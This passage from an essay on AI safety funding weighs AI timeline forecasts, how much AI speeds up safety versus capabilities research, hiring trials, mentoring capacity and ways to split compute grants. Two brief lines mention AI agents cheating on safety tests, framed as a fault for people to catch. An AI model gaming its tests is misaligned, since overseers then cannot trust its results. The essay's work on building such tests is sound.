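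Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right, a funder should support people who already have good judgement, along with anyone who can do useful work within weeks. A year-long training programme starting now would end too late for most trainees to direct research. Advocates and policy staff could still be useful after AI overtakes researchers, because someone has to persuade companies and governments to act on what the AI finds.

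Other forecasts allow for far more time. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord gives an 80% range of 3 to 100 years for the arrival of AI with general human-level abilities. Ord wrote this in March 2026, before the evidence that led Lifland and colleagues to shorten their forecasts, so the near end of the range now deserves more weight. But even a small chance of a long wait is a reason to keep training new researchers, because the field will otherwise run out of experts.

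*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers a scenario in which AI takes until 2045 to fully automate its own development. The current AI safety community would have twenty more years to understand the problem and accumulate resources, but the field might be crowded by then, and good uses for the money might be harder to find. In this scenario, a researcher trained now could work for many years before AI overtook them, and funders would have plenty of time to see who is good. Backing only today's proven researchers would be a mistake, because many of them would retire or move on.

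Money could also be scarcer if progress is slow. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that many safety funders' wealth depends heavily on AI. One commenter cited an AI's estimate of 10% and thought the true figure might be higher. A crash would probably both slow AI down and shrink safety budgets, so a funder that wants to train people for a long period when taste is scarce might need to set aside the money now. Another commenter thought the loss might matter less because safety funding would also be less urgent if AI slowed down.

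### What if capabilities research speeds up first?

How fast safety research needs to move depends on how fast capabilities research is making AI more powerful. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes a situation in which huge numbers of capable AIs are advancing capabilities while safety research is still limited by the slow pace of human researchers. Companies would then have to hold back their AI or hope that the safety problem needs little work.

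Capabilities research is in some ways better placed than safety research to benefit from AI labour. It often produces a clear score, such as a benchmark result, and companies have a strong commercial reason to automate it. Safety research includes more questions that nobody yet knows how to test. But capabilities research also relies on large training runs, which extra AI labour can't carry out without enough computing power. Many safety experiments need much less computing power.

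In a hypothetical case, capabilities researchers would take five years to build dangerous AI and safety researchers would take four years to prepare for it, both without AI's help. Safety researchers would be ready a year early. If AI makes capabilities research three times as fast but safety research only 1.5 times as fast, dangerous AI arrives after 20 months and the safety work takes 32. Safety research would have to become 2.4 times as fast to finish in time.

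Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI already makes overall progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. They stress that this is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on compute and other inputs.

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* gives a much rougher estimate for safety, based on a project to break neural networks down into simpler parts. Its author first estimated that better tools could make the work 3–5 times as fast without better models, and that slightly better models could make it ten times as fast. Two months later, the author cut the estimate for tools to 1.5–2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, which made the work much less suitable for automation. A batch of experiments that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were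 harder to interpret.

Some safety research speeds up early too, such as the search for ways to fix known faults, where Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents beat the best human ideas. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because often people can only think about it. But if AI automates empirical research first, it can run many tests that help automate conceptual research.

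This order suggests dividing the work between strong researchers and a larger group. Strong researchers can decide what a test must show before anyone should trust its result. The larger group can use agents to build tests for many different faults, and can look for ways to cheat those tests. The faster people turn safety problems into reliable tests, the less safety research will lag behind capabilities research.

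### Hiring tests, mentoring and compute grants

Employers need hiring tests that measure judgement without taking too much of a senior researcher's time. In interviews with MATS Research, some organisations said even three-month fellowship projects were often too short to show who could work independently. Others suggested four-week work trials, which could screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

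Shorter trials can be just as good at finding strong people, even if each one reveals less, if the employer tries more candidates. In the same model of selection with σ at 1, an employer that picks the best ten of 50 candidates after a three-month trial with a correlation of 0.5 gets people who are 1.8 times as productive as average. An employer that picks the best ten of 250 after a four-week trial with a correlation of 0.3 does equally well. This assumes that the 200 extra candidates are as strong as the first 50 and that someone has time to supervise them all. The shorter trial also gets people to work two months sooner, which matters a lot if human taste will be scarce for only a year or two.

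Agents can run small experiments cheaply enough that an employer could also test candidates by asking them to predict the results of fifty. This would measure only the forecasting part of taste, but it wouldn't depend on one interviewer's opinion. If taste stays scarce for many years, employers could repeat the test to see whose judgement is improving. If AI soon makes better predictions than any candidate, employers will need to test something else, such as whether people notice when an agent has cheated.

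Mentors face a similar choice. If human taste will be valuable for only a short time, they should mostly take on people who need little help and spend the rest of their time directing agents. If it will stay valuable for longer, they also need to train successors. Research managers can make it easier to do both, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that they don't have to be great researchers. Suppose a senior scientist has ten hours a week for supervision and each junior needs five. If a manager takes over three of each junior's five hours, the scientist can supervise five juniors instead of two.

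Compute is easier to divide than a mentor's time. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026), Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A funder with a fixed amount of compute could give a small grant to every applicant or a large one to the most promising tenth.

Suppose 100 applicants with equal shares of the compute would together produce 100 units of research. If ten of them instead split all of it equally, each would have ten times as much compute, and the Google researcher's guess implies that each would be about five times as productive.

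| Spread (σ) and accuracy of the signal (ρ) | Output if ten times the compute makes someone 5 times as productive | Output if it makes them 3 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 | 109 | 65 |
| σ = 1.5, ρ = 0.3 | 101 | 61 |
| σ = 1.5, ρ = 0.5 | 149 | 89 |

Concentrating the compute is clearly better than equal shares only if researchers differ a lot, the funder can pick them fairly well, and each can make good use of a large grant. The last condition may be the hardest to meet. The guess was about a large programme, and one person may not have time to check ten times as many results. If ten times the compute makes each chosen researcher only three times as productive, equal shares do better in every row of the table.

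The funder can also start with small grants and give large ones to the people who use them well. Suppose σ is 1.5 and a trial grant raises the accuracy of selection from 0.3 to 0.6. The people chosen are then 3.5 times as productive as the average applicant, compared with 2.0 times without the trial. If output is proportional to the money left for the main grants, the trial is worth running if it costs less than about 40% of the budget. It also has to be quick, because a year-long trial could use up most of the time in which human judgement still makes a difference.
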